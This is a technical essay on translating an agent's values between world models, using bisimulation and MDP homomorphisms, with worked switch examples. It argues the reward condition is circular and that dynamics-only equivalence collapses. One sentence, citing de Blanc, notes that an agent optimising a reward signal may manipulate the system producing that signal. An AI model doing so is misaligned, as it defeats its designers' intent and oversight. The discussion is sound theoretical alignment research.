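# Reward dependence of bisimulation and the circularity problem in translating values between world models

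## What is being translated, and what do bisimulation and homomorphism require?

An agent that plans needs a model of the world that lists the possible situations and describes how each action leads from one situation to others. It also needs a goal, which usually refers to the situations on that list. If the agent later adopts a better model with a different list, the old goal may no longer assign a value to anything the agent now thinks exists. This is called an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means an inventory of what exists.

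One remedy is to match each state of the new model to a state of the old one that behaves the same way, and give it the same worth. Theoretical computer science has exact definitions of behaving the same way, and the standard ones for decision problems are bisimulation and the homomorphism of Markov decision processes (MDPs). Both compare rewards as well as behaviour, so each model needs a reward function before any states can be matched. In an ontological crisis, the new model has no reward function yet, and the purpose of the matching is to find one.

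### The agent that learns quantum physics

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that has a classical model of physics and the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In this model, temperature depends on how atoms move, so a programmer can write the goal as a function of the atoms. The agent then replaces the model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent probably predicts the same region better than before, but it can no longer compute whether a given state is good.

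De Blanc expects capable agents to meet this problem because programmers can assign utilities by hand only to a model they understand, and an agent that could never leave such a model would not be very powerful. The natural design therefore starts the agent with a model its programmers understand, defines its goal in that model, and lets the agent upgrade the model later.

A goal defined on the agent's percepts would not need translating between world models, since the stream of inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about its causes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical universal agent, works this way and maximises the values that arrive through a reward channel. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because the builders of an agent care about what it does to its environment, any signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate the system that produces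 the signal. He therefore defines the goal on states of the world, so it has to be translated.

The formal set-up is small. An agent might spread its belief over many models, but two are enough to pose the problem: the old model $O_0$, on which the programmer has written a utility $U$, and the new model $O_1$, which the agent now believes. Suppose that a function $\phi$ sends each new state to an old one. Composing the two functions, that is, applying $\phi$ first and $U$ to the result, gives a utility on the new model:

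$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = U(\phi(s)) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ of } O_1.$$

The map $\phi$ goes from the agent's new model to its old one. This is the right direction because every new state needs a utility, and the old utility function is defined only on old states. Several new states may map to the same old state, and some old states may have no new counterpart. De Blanc also allows $\phi$ to be uncertain, so that it returns a probability distribution over old states. If a new state corresponds to an old state of utility 1 with probability 0.7, and to one of utility 0 with probability 0.3, its expected utility is 0.7.

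The difficulty lies in choosing $\phi$. Any function from new states to old ones yields a well-defined utility, including one that sends every quantum state to some classical state with the right temperature. An agent using that translation would rate every outcome as good. De Blanc proposes choosing $\phi$ by matching the two models' transitions and sensor readings, an approach that borrows the idea of bisimulation.

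### States, actions and rewards

The definitions of bisimulation and homomorphism used here apply to Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition probability $P(s,a,t)$ of moving to state $t$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and an expected reward $R(s,a)$ for taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The model's dynamics are its transition probabilities, without the rewards.

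A very small MDP is enough for most purposes. An agent believes the world consists of one switch that is either on or off. The agent earns a reward of 1 in every step that begins with the switch on. Of its two actions, $a$ flips the switch with probability 0.1 and $b$ flips it with probability 0.5.

| State | Action | Probability of off next | Probability of on next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
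| off | a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| off | b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| on | a | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| on | b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value in a state is the sum of rewards the agent can expect from there, with each later reward shrunk by a further factor $\gamma$, the discount, which lies between 0 and 1. The optimal values satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{t} P(s,a,t)\, V^*(t), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a),$$

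where $Q^*$ is the value of taking a particular action first and acting optimally afterwards. For the switch, the best policy is to take $b$ when the switch is off, because that offers the better chance of turning it on, and to take $a$ when it is on, because that is less likely to disturb it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the optimal values come out at about 8.59 for on and 7.03 for off.

De Blanc uses the term "utility", while the MDP literature uses "reward". We can turn a utility on states into a reward by setting $R(s,a) = U(s)$ for every action, so "reward" will cover both from here on. A reward in this sense is a function on the states (and perhaps actions) of a model. Unlike the signal in AIXI's reward channel, its values need not reach the agent's sensors. When $\phi$ carries such a function from the old model to the new one, the result is the translated reward.

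### Bisimulation

Robin Milner and David Park invented bisimulation around 1980 in the theory of concurrent processes, where the aim was to tell when two systems are indistinguishable in their behaviour. Larsen and Skou extended it to probabilistic systems in 1991, and Givan, Dean and Greig defined it for MDPs in 2003. Their definition starts from an equivalence relation on the states, or, what comes to the same thing, from a partition: a division of the states into blocks that do not overlap and together cover everything. As Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) restate it in *DeepMDP*, the relation is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same block satisfy two conditions for every action $a$:

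$$R(s,a) = R(t,a),$$

$$\sum_{u \in C} P(s,a,u) = \sum_{u \in C} P(t,a,u) \quad \text{for every block } C.$$

The second condition compares transition probabilities summed over blocks. Two equivalent states must move into each block with equal probability, but they need not have any successors in common. We call a partition closed if it meets the second condition, whether or not it meets the first. Dean and Givan (1997) call such a partition "homogeneous" in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*.

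A bisimulation always exists, because the partition that puts every state in its own block satisfies both conditions. The interesting one is the coarsest, which has the fewest and largest blocks, and two states are bisimilar if they share a block of it. Gelada and colleagues give an example from the Atari game *Asteroids*, in which the colours of the asteroids vary at random without affecting play. Two screens that differ only in those colours are bisimilar under the game's own scoring. A player who earned points for red asteroids would need to distinguish the screens.

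Comparing an old model with a new one requires the version of bisimulation for two separate MDPs, which Ravindran also sets out. The two MDPs share a set of actions, and a relation pairs their states so that every state in each MDP has at least one partner in the other. Two states in the same MDP belong to the same block if a chain of partners connects them. The relation is a bisimulation if, for every action, partners have equal rewards and equal probabilities of entering corresponding blocks.

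### MDP homomorphism

A homomorphism serves the same purpose but uses a function instead of a relation. It maps a detailed model onto a simpler one, losing some distinctions but preserving the behaviour of those that remain. The form used today comes from Ravindran and Barto's *SMDP Homomorphisms*, which states it for a more general kind of process in which actions can take varying lengths of time. If every action takes one step, the definition is as follows.

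Let the detailed model have transition probabilities $P$ and rewards $R$, and let the simpler one have $P'$ and $R'$. A homomorphism consists of a function $f$ from the detailed states onto the simpler states and, for each detailed state $s$, a function $g_s$ from the actions available in $s$ onto the actions available in $f(s)$. For all states $s$ and $t$ and every action $a$ it must satisfy

$$P'(f(s),\, g_s(a),\, f(t)) = \sum_{u \,:\, f(u) = f(t)} P(s,a,u),$$

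$$R'(f(s),\, g_s(a)) = R(s,a).$$

The first equation requires the probability of moving between two simple states to equal the total probability of moving from a detailed state to any of the detailed states that $f$ merges into the target. The second requires equal rewards.

What is new compared with bisimulation is the family of functions $g_s$. They allow the names of the actions to change, and to change differently from state to state. Ravindran and Barto illustrate this with a square grid that has a goal in one corner and is symmetric about the diagonal through it. State A lies on one side of the diagonal and state B is its mirror image on the other. Going east from A has the same effect as going north from B, since both lead one step closer to the goal and to squares that are again mirror images. Plain bisimulation cannot merge A and B, because it compares east with east. A homomorphism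 can: $f$ sends both to a single state, $g_A$ leaves east as east, and $g_B$ renames north as east. (The reflection itself is an automorphism, an invertible map of a model onto itself.)

Apart from the renaming of actions, the two notions are nearly equivalent. Ravindran proves that a bisimulation between two MDPs exists exactly when some third MDP is a homomorphic image of both, with action names unchanged. If the new model is a more detailed version of the old one, the natural candidate for a translation is a homomorphism from new to old, whose function $f$ has the same direction as de Blanc's $\phi$. If each model has distinctions that the other lacks, one can still look for a bisimulation, which means looking for a coarser model that is a homomorphic image of both.

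### Finding the partition

The definition of bisimulation describes the blocks in terms of the blocks themselves, so it does not directly show how to find them. Partition refinement finds them by first grouping together all states that have the same rewards. It then takes a block whose states differ, under some action, in their probability of entering some block, and splits it so that the states in each new block have the same probability. Each split may expose new differences, so the process repeats until none remain. Since blocks are only split and never merged, the procedure must stop, and it stops at the coarsest bisimulation.

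Ravindran works through an example with four states and two actions.

| From | Under action 1 | Under action 2 | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | s2 (0.8), s3 (0.2) | s2 (0.2), s3 (0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | s1 (0.2), s4 (0.8) | s1 (0.8), s4 (0.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| s3 | s1 (0.8), s4 (0.2) | s1 (0.2), s4 (0.8) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| s4 | s4 (1) | s4 (1) | 0 | 0 |

We start with bisimulation, which matches each action only with itself. Grouping states by reward puts s1 and s4 in one block, because neither ever earns a reward, and puts s2 and s3 in separate blocks. The next step checks transitions, and it splits s1 from s4 because s1 always leaves the block and s4 never does. Every state is then in its own block, so bisimulation does not shrink the model.

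With renaming allowed, the same procedure runs on state-action pairs. Grouping them by reward gives three blocks: the two pairs that earn 0.8 (s2 with action 1 and s3 with action 2), the two that earn 0.2, and the four that earn nothing. This groups s2 with s3 and, for now, s1 with s4. Every pair that earns a reward leads to the group of s1 and s4 with certainty, so the two rewarded blocks stay whole. The unrewarded block must be split for the same reason as before: both actions lead from s1 to s2 or s3, but from s4 back to s4. This split separates s1 from s4. No further splits are needed, because both pairs that earn 0.8 reach s1 with probability 0.2 and s4 with probability 0.8, while both pairs that earn 0.2 reach s1 with probability 0.8 and s4 with probability 0.2. The result is a three-state model in which s2 and s3 are merged.

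The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of final blocks and in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. Dean and Givan showed that, from any starting partition, their algorithm finds the coarsest closed partition that refines it. The apparent circularity in the definition of the blocks is therefore harmless, because the algorithm doesn't need to know the blocks in advance. It does need a starting partition, which the rewards determine for a bisimulation.

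### What the reward condition buys

The reward condition is there for a reason. Those who developed these definitions wanted to solve large decision problems by solving small ones, and for that the small model has to agree with the large one about what is worth doing. Extending a result of Givan, Dean and Greig, Ravindran proves that under a homomorphism the optimal values agree exactly:

$$Q^*(s,a) = Q^*(f(s),\, g_s(a)).$$

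The proof is by induction on the number of steps the agent has left. With one step left, the value of an action is its reward, so this first step of the induction needs the reward equation, which makes rewards equal in the two models. Suppose values are equal in the two models with some number of steps left, and add a step. The value of an action is then its reward plus the discounted average of the values of the successor states. All the states that $f$ merges have the same value, so the average depends only on the probability of entering each block, and the transition equation makes those probabilities equal. Because the rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the values are also equal when the number of steps is unlimited.

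Ravindran proves that an optimal policy in the simple model can also be lifted to an optimal policy in the detailed model. To lift it, the agent divides the probability of each simple action evenly among the detailed actions that $g_s$ maps to it. If the simple policy mixes two actions 60 to 40 and the renaming swaps their names in state $s$, then the agent in $s$ mixes them 40 to 60. If $g_s$ instead maps both of the agent's actions in $s$ to a single simple action, the agent takes each half the time.

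This is more than equal values would guarantee. Merging states whenever their optimal values are equal would produce a model at least as small, and often smaller. But Ravindran notes that equal values do not guarantee any relation between the optimal policies of the two models. Finding the optimal values also usually requires solving the problem first. Bisimulation and homomorphism can be applied before then, using only the description of the model, provided that it includes the rewards.

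### From equivalence to distance

Bisimulation is all or nothing. If two states have identical prospects but their immediate rewards differ by a hair, they are no more equivalent than two states with nothing in common. For this reason Ferns and colleagues (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the relation with a distance that says how far two states are from being bisimilar. In the version that Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023) give in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, the distance $d$ is the unique solution of

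$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big( \underbrace{|R(s,a) - R(t,a)|}_{\text{reward term}} + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(s,a,\cdot),\, P(t,a,\cdot)\big) \Big).$$

The second term compares the two probability distributions over next states. $W_d$ is the Kantorovich (or Wasserstein) distance, the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, we compute it by starting with a distance of zero between all states and applying the formula repeatedly. Each application shrinks the error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size.

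In the single-switch example, the rewards of on and off differ by 1 for every action, so the first round gives a distance of 1. Transitions begin to count in the second round. After action $b$ the switch is equally likely to be on or off wherever it started, so the Kantorovich term is zero. After action $a$ it is on with probability 0.9 from one starting state and 0.1 from the other, so turning one distribution into the other means moving 0.8 of the probability from on to off. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance rises to $1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 1 = 1.72$, then to about 2.24 in the third round, and converges to about 3.57.

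Two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and the difference between their optimal values is never larger than their distance. For the switch, that difference is about 1.56, well below the distance. The distance can be much larger than the difference in value because it takes the worst case over all actions, including those no good policy would choose.

After twenty years of further work, the definition of a homomorphism still depends on the reward. In *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) define an MDP homomorphism with the same two equations as above. They find this definition too restrictive for many practical purposes and propose a looser one, under which the values in the two models need only be linearly related. It also has one equation for transitions and one for rewards.

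Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, apply bisimulation to whole histories of observations and actions, because a robot with a camera never sees the state of the world directly. Two histories are equivalent if every action gives them the same distribution of immediate rewards and the same probabilities of moving into each group of equivalent histories. The system they train on this principle learns a compressed internal state that must predict the reward and the next internal state. They want a self-driving car's internal state, for example, to include traffic lights but not the leaves on the trees. Leaves count as a distraction because the reward for driving does not depend on them, directly or through anything they cause. If the reward did depend on them, the internal state would have to include them.

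### One switch becomes two

The agent with the single switch now comes to believe that there are two switches. Its new model has four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is 1 if the first switch is on and the second digit is 1 if the second switch is on. The actions are still $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ flips each switch independently with probability 0.1, and action $b$ flips each independently with probability 0.5. The probability of each transition is therefore the product of the probabilities for the two switches.

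| What changes | Under action a | Under action b |
|---|---|---|
| neither switch | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| only the first | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| only the second | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| both | 0.01 | 0.25 |

From 10, for instance, action $a$ keeps the state at 10 with probability 0.81, moves it to 00 or 11 with probability 0.09 each, and to 01 with probability 0.01.

Unlike the table for the single switch, this one has no column of rewards. A function $\phi$ from the four new states to the two old ones would supply them, and there are sixteen such functions. One depends only on the first switch, and its translated reward is 1 in 10 and 11. Another depends only on the second switch, and its translated reward is 1 in 01 and 11. A third maps a state to "on" whenever the two new switches agree, so 00, where both are off, gets the same reward as 11.

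## Why does using them to translate a reward go in a circle?

A homomorphism from the new model to the old one ought to single out one of those sixteen functions. Let $f$ send new states to old ones, and let $g_s$ rename the actions available in new state $s$. The transition condition compares the dynamics of the two models, and the agent knows both. With the subscripts "old" and "new" for the two models, the reward condition is

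$$R_{\text{old}}(f(s),\, g_s(a)) = R_{\text{new}}(s,a).$$

The agent also knows the old reward, and it planned to find $f$ first and then use it to derive $R_{\text{new}}$. But it needs $R_{\text{new}}$ to test a candidate $f$ against this equation, so it cannot determine either unknown before the other.

Partition refinement gets stuck at the same point, because without rewards on the new model it has no starting partition.

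Researchers who transfer policies between tasks can use the same equations without circularity because both tasks come with rewards. *ASPECT* (2026), a transfer method, splits each state into a structural part that the two tasks share and a semantic part that differs. It accepts a map between the semantic parts only if the reward in each target state equals the reward in the source state it maps to. Both rewards are known, so this test can rule out a bad map.

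Knowing the reward narrows down the ways to match one grid to another. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that moving a grid's goal from one corner to another leaves the problem the same up to a renaming of squares and actions. Rotations and reflections map a square grid onto itself in eight ways, all of which preserve the dynamics if the actions are renamed to match. If the goal is in the north-east corner of one grid and the south-east corner of the other, only two of these maps send goal to goal. If the goal in the second grid is unmarked, all eight remain possible, and the first grid's goal could correspond to any corner of the second.

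### The reward condition rejects nothing

Take any $f$ and $g_s$ that satisfy the transition condition, and define the new reward as the translated one:

$$R_{\text{new}}(s,a) = R_{\text{old}}(f(s),\, g_s(a)).$$

This is the reward condition itself, so it holds for every state and action, and $f$ and $g_s$ form a full homomorphism. No other new reward satisfies it for the same maps. Each map that preserves the dynamics therefore has exactly one reward that makes it a full homomorphism, so the reward condition rules out no maps beyond those the dynamics already rule out.

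The proof uses no property of the old reward, so the same maps pass if we replace $R_{\text{old}}$ with its negative. An agent that wants the switch on and an agent that wants it off would get the same list of candidates, so an agent's values don't affect which states it matches.

Ravindran's theorem that a homomorphism preserves optimal values doesn't help either, because it applies to every map on the list. It shows that the agent can do as well in the new model as in the old one when measured by the translated reward, but whether that reward is correct is still in doubt.

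De Blanc's criterion for choosing $\phi$ has no reward term, and adding one would not have changed the choice. The term would have measured the difference between a new state's translated reward and the reward of its old counterpart, and that difference is zero for every $\phi$.

### Four maps for two switches

For the agent with two switches, we can check all sixteen functions. After action $b$, the old switch is on with probability 0.5 and the four new states are equally likely, so a function that preserves the dynamics must send exactly two new states to "on". Action $a$ leaves the old switch as it was with probability 0.9, so it must also keep the new state within its block, the pair of states sent to the same old state, with probability 0.9.

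| What the function does | How many | Probability of entering the "on" block under b | Probability of staying in the same block under a | Preserves the dynamics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sends every state to the same place | 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 | no |
| sends one or three states to "on" | 8 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.81, 0.91 or 0.99 | no |
| reads whether the switches differ, or the reverse | 2 | 0.5 | 0.82 | no |
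| reads the first switch, or the reverse | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | yes |
| reads the second switch, or the reverse | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | yes |

"The switches differ" fails because action $a$ leaves its truth value unchanged only when neither switch flips, with probability 0.81, or both do, with probability 0.01. The total is 0.82, but the old model requires 0.9. The constant functions fail because they never change value, whereas the old switch does. Renaming the actions would not make any of the twelve work, since the old model has no action with the probabilities they need.

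The transition condition excludes many functions, including the one that sends everything to "on", which would have let the agent rate every outcome as good. It can't rule out any of the remaining four, because swapping the two switches, or exchanging on and off, leaves the dynamics unchanged. Each of these four functions gives a different reward.

| Function | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
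| first switch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| first switch, reversed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| second switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| second switch, reversed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The optimal values under each of these rewards are again 8.59 and 7.03, and the best policy is to take $a$ in the rewarded states and $b$ elsewhere. But the choice of reward affects how much of the true reward the agent earns. An agent that adopts the reward for the first switch keeps that switch on in five out of six steps over the long run. If the right translation was the second switch, the agent earns the true reward in half of all steps, the same as if it acted at random. If the right translation was the first switch reversed, it earns the true reward in one step out of six, and no policy could do worse in the long run.

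Spreading belief over the candidate functions, as de Blanc's uncertain $\phi$ allows, doesn't solve the problem. If each has a probability of one quarter, every state has an expected reward of 0.5, and the agent no longer has any preferences.

### When the new model is the coarser one

So far the new model has been the more detailed of the two. It can also be simpler. In Newton's mechanics every body has a velocity relative to absolute space. An agent that gives up absolute space keeps only the velocities of bodies relative to one another, and old states that differed only in absolute velocity become a single new state. The natural map now runs from old states to new ones, and the reward condition becomes

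$$R_{\text{new}}(f(s),\, g_s(a)) = R_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

The known reward now belongs to the more detailed model, and it rules out some maps. If $f$ merges two old states whose rewards differ under matching actions, the new state would need two different rewards. For example, if an agent valued being at absolute rest and its new model merged rest with motion, no reward on the new model could satisfy the equation.

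We can also reverse the switch example. Suppose the old model has two switches, with a reward of 1 whenever the first is on, and the new model has only one switch. The same four functions preserve the dynamics. The two that depend on the second switch fail because they merge 10 with 00, which have different rewards. The other two copy the first switch or reverse it. Copying makes the new "on" worth 1 and reversing makes the new "off" worth 1, so even here the old reward rules out only two of the four functions.

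If the old reward was 1 in state 11 alone, all four functions fail because each merges 11 with an unrewarded state, so the agent has to accept an approximation. In *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, Taylor, Precup and Panangaden give each merged state the average reward of its members and bound the resulting error in value by how far apart those members were. With this averaging, the function that reads the first switch would give the new "on" state a reward of 0.5 and the new "off" state a reward of 0.

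No new state may have two old partners with different rewards. This rule covers both directions, as well as bisimulations in which each model has distinctions the other lacks. A function from new states to old ones gives every new state exactly one partner, so the rule always holds. An agent that discovers more detail in the world has such a function.

### Distances between two models

Replacing exact equivalence with a distance doesn't remove the problem. In *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, Castro and Precup (2010) computed a policy on a small task and used bisimulation-style distances to decide which of its actions to carry over to a large one. Both tasks had rewards. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes the general pattern, in which states of two MDPs are close if both their transitions and their rewards are similar.

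*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) develops the theory for two MDPs with the same actions. Its formula is the one for a single MDP, except that it compares an old state $x$ with a new state $s$, so the reward term becomes $|R_{\text{old}}(x,a) - R_{\text{new}}(s,a)|$. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends the definition to MDPs with different actions and recommends transferring policies with a map that sends each target state to the nearest source state. Using this map to translate a reward is circular because the formula needs $R_{\text{new}}$, the reward that the translation is supposed to produce.

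Suppose we fill in the new model's missing reward by translating the old one through some $f$ that preserves the dynamics and leaves action names unchanged. Then every new state $s$ is at distance zero from its counterpart $f(s)$. To prove this, we set all distances to zero and apply the formula repeatedly. Assume that after some number of rounds each new state $u$ is at distance zero from $f(u)$. In the next round, the reward term for $s$ and $f(s)$ is zero because we gave $s$ the same rewards as $f(s)$. For the Kantorovich term, we can move the probability on each successor $u$ to $f(u)$. By the transition condition, this produces the old model's distribution over next states, and each move is over a distance of zero, so this term is also zero. The distance between $s$ and $f(s)$ therefore stays zero in every round and in the limit.

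In the switch example, the reward for the first switch puts state 10 at distance 0 from "on" and 3.57 from "off". The reward for the second switch swaps these distances. Matching each state to the nearest one therefore returns whichever function supplied the reward. Tao and colleagues also bound how much value a transferred policy can lose, but if the old policy is optimal, their bound is zero under all four functions.

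### Too many solutions

A circular definition can fail because nothing satisfies it or because too many things do. When the new model is more detailed, the two equations for $f$ and $R_{\text{new}}$ have a solution whenever some map preserves the dynamics. For the switches, they have four solutions and provide no way to choose among them, so the translation is underdetermined rather than contradictory.

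Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study a similar situation, in which a system tries to learn a reward from data that several rewards fit equally well. They call such a reward partially identifiable. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit lead to the same result in the intended use, such as choosing a good policy. It is not harmless in the switch example, because in state 10 action $a$ is better under two of the four rewards and $b$ is better under the other two.

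Skalse and colleagues also show that an ambiguity can be harmless in one environment and serious in another, even if both have the same states, so that no correspondence between states is needed. In their setting, rewards may depend on the state an action leads to. Suppose a switch is off and pressing a button turns it on half the time. A reward of 0.5 for every press has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for a press that works and 0 for one that doesn't. In an environment where the button works nine times in ten, the expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.9. They prove that if the data determine only the expected rewards in the first environment, the expected reward in the second could have any value wherever the transition probabilities differ.

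Transfer methods reduce the ambiguity by using more tasks. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (2019) takes tasks that experts have demonstrated in both domains and looks for a correspondence that fits all of them. Each extra task can only shrink the set of possible correspondences. But an agent in an ontological crisis has no such demonstrations in its new model.

### Guessing the reward and recomputing

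An agent could try to find the reward iteratively, as partition refinement finds the blocks. It would guess $R_{\text{new}}$, compute the distances, match each new state to the nearest old one, read off a new reward, and repeat until nothing changes.

If the guess comes from one of the four functions that preserve the dynamics, the loop stops at once, because every state is already at distance zero from its counterpart. But the loop can also leave bad guesses unchanged. If the agent guesses a reward of 1 whenever the switches differ, state 10 is at distance 1.70 from "on" and 4.06 from "off", so the agent matches it to "on" and gets the same guess back. If the agent guesses zero everywhere, all four states are at distance 7.03 from "off" and 8.59 from "on", so it matches them all to "off" and gets zero everywhere again.

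The same happens with all sixteen functions. A guess built from any of them immediately makes each new state differ from the wrong old state by a full unit of reward, and in this example the dynamics never outweigh that difference. Any other guess becomes one of the sixteen after one round and then stops changing. Partition refinement does better because it starts from known rewards and splits a group of states only when it finds a real discrepancy.

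The agent could accept a result only if every state ends at distance zero from its match. This rule would reject twelve of the sixteen and keep the four that the transition condition had already picked out without any guessing.

In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) ran a related loop on simulated control problems. An agent has to imitate an expert with a different body, using one demonstration and without being given a reward. In each round, it matches its recent behaviour to the expert's by comparing the distances between pairs of moments within each recording. It then rewards itself for behaviour that fits the match and trains on that reward.

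The agent often learned the task, so a loop like this can find a good correspondence. But even when the two tasks are identical up to a distance-preserving map, Fickinger and colleagues can prove only that the result is optimal up to such a map, which may be a rotation or a reflection. A mirror image of the right behaviour can therefore score as well as the right behaviour. In practice, they run the method from several random starting points, which was enough to find an optimal policy in their experiments. Identifying the successful run requires the true reward for the agent's own task, which the experimenters had but the agent with two switches does not.

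## What is left if the reward condition is dropped?

The agent with two switches knows the transition probabilities of both models, so it could drop the reward condition and keep the rest. This leaves a dynamics-only equivalence, which is a bisimulation or homomorphism that only has to preserve transitions. Within a single model, a dynamics-only bisimulation is a closed partition. Dropping the reward condition removes the circularity, but the coarsest bisimulation, which was the useful one when there were rewards, now merges all states into one.

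### One block holds everything

Put all the states of a model into one block. Whatever the agent does, its next state is in that block:

$$\sum_{u \in S} P(s,a,u) = 1 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

There is only one block, so every state has probability 1 of transitioning into it. The partition is closed, and no partition is coarser. The argument relies only on probabilities summing to 1, so it applies equally to a model of quantum physics and a model of a light switch. Dean and Givan's refinement algorithm would start from this single block and stop without splitting it.

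The merged states can differ in ways that look important. In Ravindran's four-state example, the agent always leaves s1 and can never leave s4, but refinement separated these two states only because the rewards had already set s2 and s3 apart. Without the rewards, s1 and s4 are equivalent.

The same thing happens between two models with the same actions. The relation that pairs every old state with every new state satisfies the transition condition, so any two such models are bisimilar. For the switches, each of the four new states is paired with both "on" and "off", which have different rewards, so the agent can't use the pairing to assign a reward to any new state. Requiring a homomorphism from the new model onto the old one avoids this, since the map has to reach both old states, and leaves the four functions found earlier as candidates. The collapse affects an agent that relies on the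 coarsest equivalence to decide which distinctions to keep.

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, prove a version of this result for a learner that has seen only part of its world. They require the two conditions of bisimulation only for states that have positive probability under a given distribution, because the learner has no information about other states. If every action in each of these states earns zero reward, then merging all states into one is a valid bisimulation on the states the learner has seen. The reward condition holds because all the rewards are equal. The transition condition holds because the only block is the whole state space, so each state enters it with probability 1. The same proof works for any other constant reward.

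### Without rewards, every distance is zero

The bisimulation distance collapses too. With the reward term removed, its formula becomes

$$d(s,t) = \gamma \max_a W_d\big(P(s,a,\cdot),\, P(t,a,\cdot)\big).$$

Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two states of a finite model. Turning one distribution into another never requires moving probability further than $D$, so the Kantorovich distance $W_d$ is at most $D$. Without rewards, the formula then gives $D \le \gamma D$, and because $\gamma$ is below 1, $D$ must be zero. For the single switch, the distance between on and off was about 3.57 with rewards. Without them, if the calculation starts from a distance of 1, the distance falls to 0.72, then 0.52, then 0.37, and continues towards zero.

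If the reward is zero everywhere, a distance of zero between all states is correct. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) observe in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* that this distance means all states have the same value. An agent with no reward to earn loses nothing by confusing them. But the agent with two switches does not know its reward on the new model and has no reason to think it is constant, and deleting the reward condition treats it as constant.

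### Learners that have not yet met a reward

Engineers run into this collapse when rewards are sparse, meaning almost every step earns nothing. Some systems train a neural network to compress observations into internal states whose distances match bisimulation distances. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that if the reward is always zero, a network that sends every observation to the same point satisfies this training objective. Rewards far in the future can have the same effect for a while. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong explain that the network learns while the agent is still exploring and most of its experience looks alike, so it may merge states that later turn out to lead to different rewards.

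Efroni and colleagues tested a bisimulation learner on a simulated combination lock. At each step the agent chooses one of ten actions, and a wrong choice leads to states from which it can earn nothing. It is rewarded only at the last step, with 1 for completing one secret sequence and 0.1 for another. On the shortest lock, which has five steps, a random sequence earns the full reward about once in 100,000 tries. The bisimulation learner failed to average half the best possible reward on this lock within 500,000 episodes. Efroni and colleagues' own method, which learns to predict the action sequence that led to an observation, succeeded on locks of up to 40 steps.

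The failure fits the theorem, but it is weak evidence for the collapse in particular. Three of the four other methods in the comparison also failed on the five-step lock, and none of those three uses bisimulation.

Researchers are still working around the problem. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it among the weaknesses of bisimulation methods. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the difference between two states' actual rewards with the difference between their predicted rewards, which keeps the average distance above zero in regions where the true reward is zero. The predictor learns from rewards the agent has received, so the method suits an agent whose rewards are rare. An agent in an ontological crisis can explore its new model indefinitely without receiving any, because its reward is a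 function on the old model's states and not a signal from the world.

### Unavailable actions and endings

The collapse is complete only if every action is available in every state. Ravindran and Barto point out that Givan, Dean and Greig count two states as equivalent only if the same actions are available in both. Under that rule, states with different sets of actions start in different blocks, and refinement can then split those blocks further.

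Suppose action $b$ is unavailable when both switches are on. State 11 then starts in its own block. Action $a$ leads to that block with probability 0.09 from 01 or 10, but only 0.01 from 00, so refinement separates 00 from 01 and 10. It stops with three blocks: no switch on, one on, and both on. The missing action gives refinement an initial difference to start from, as a reward would have.

Renaming actions can remove even this difference. Ravindran and Barto require only that every action available in one state has an equivalent available in the other. A homomorphism can therefore send the whole model to a single state with a single action. In each state, $g_s$ maps every available action, whether there are two or one, to that single action. Both sides of the transition equation then equal 1.

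This works because their definition of an MDP gives every state at least one action. Whether final states merge with the rest depends on how the modeller represents the end of an episode. A final state that leads back to itself forever, like s4, does merge. If the modeller instead gives final states no actions, which their definition rules out, there is nothing to rename, so final states stay separate from the others. Refinement then also separates states that differ in their chances of reaching a final state.

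### Keeping every state separate

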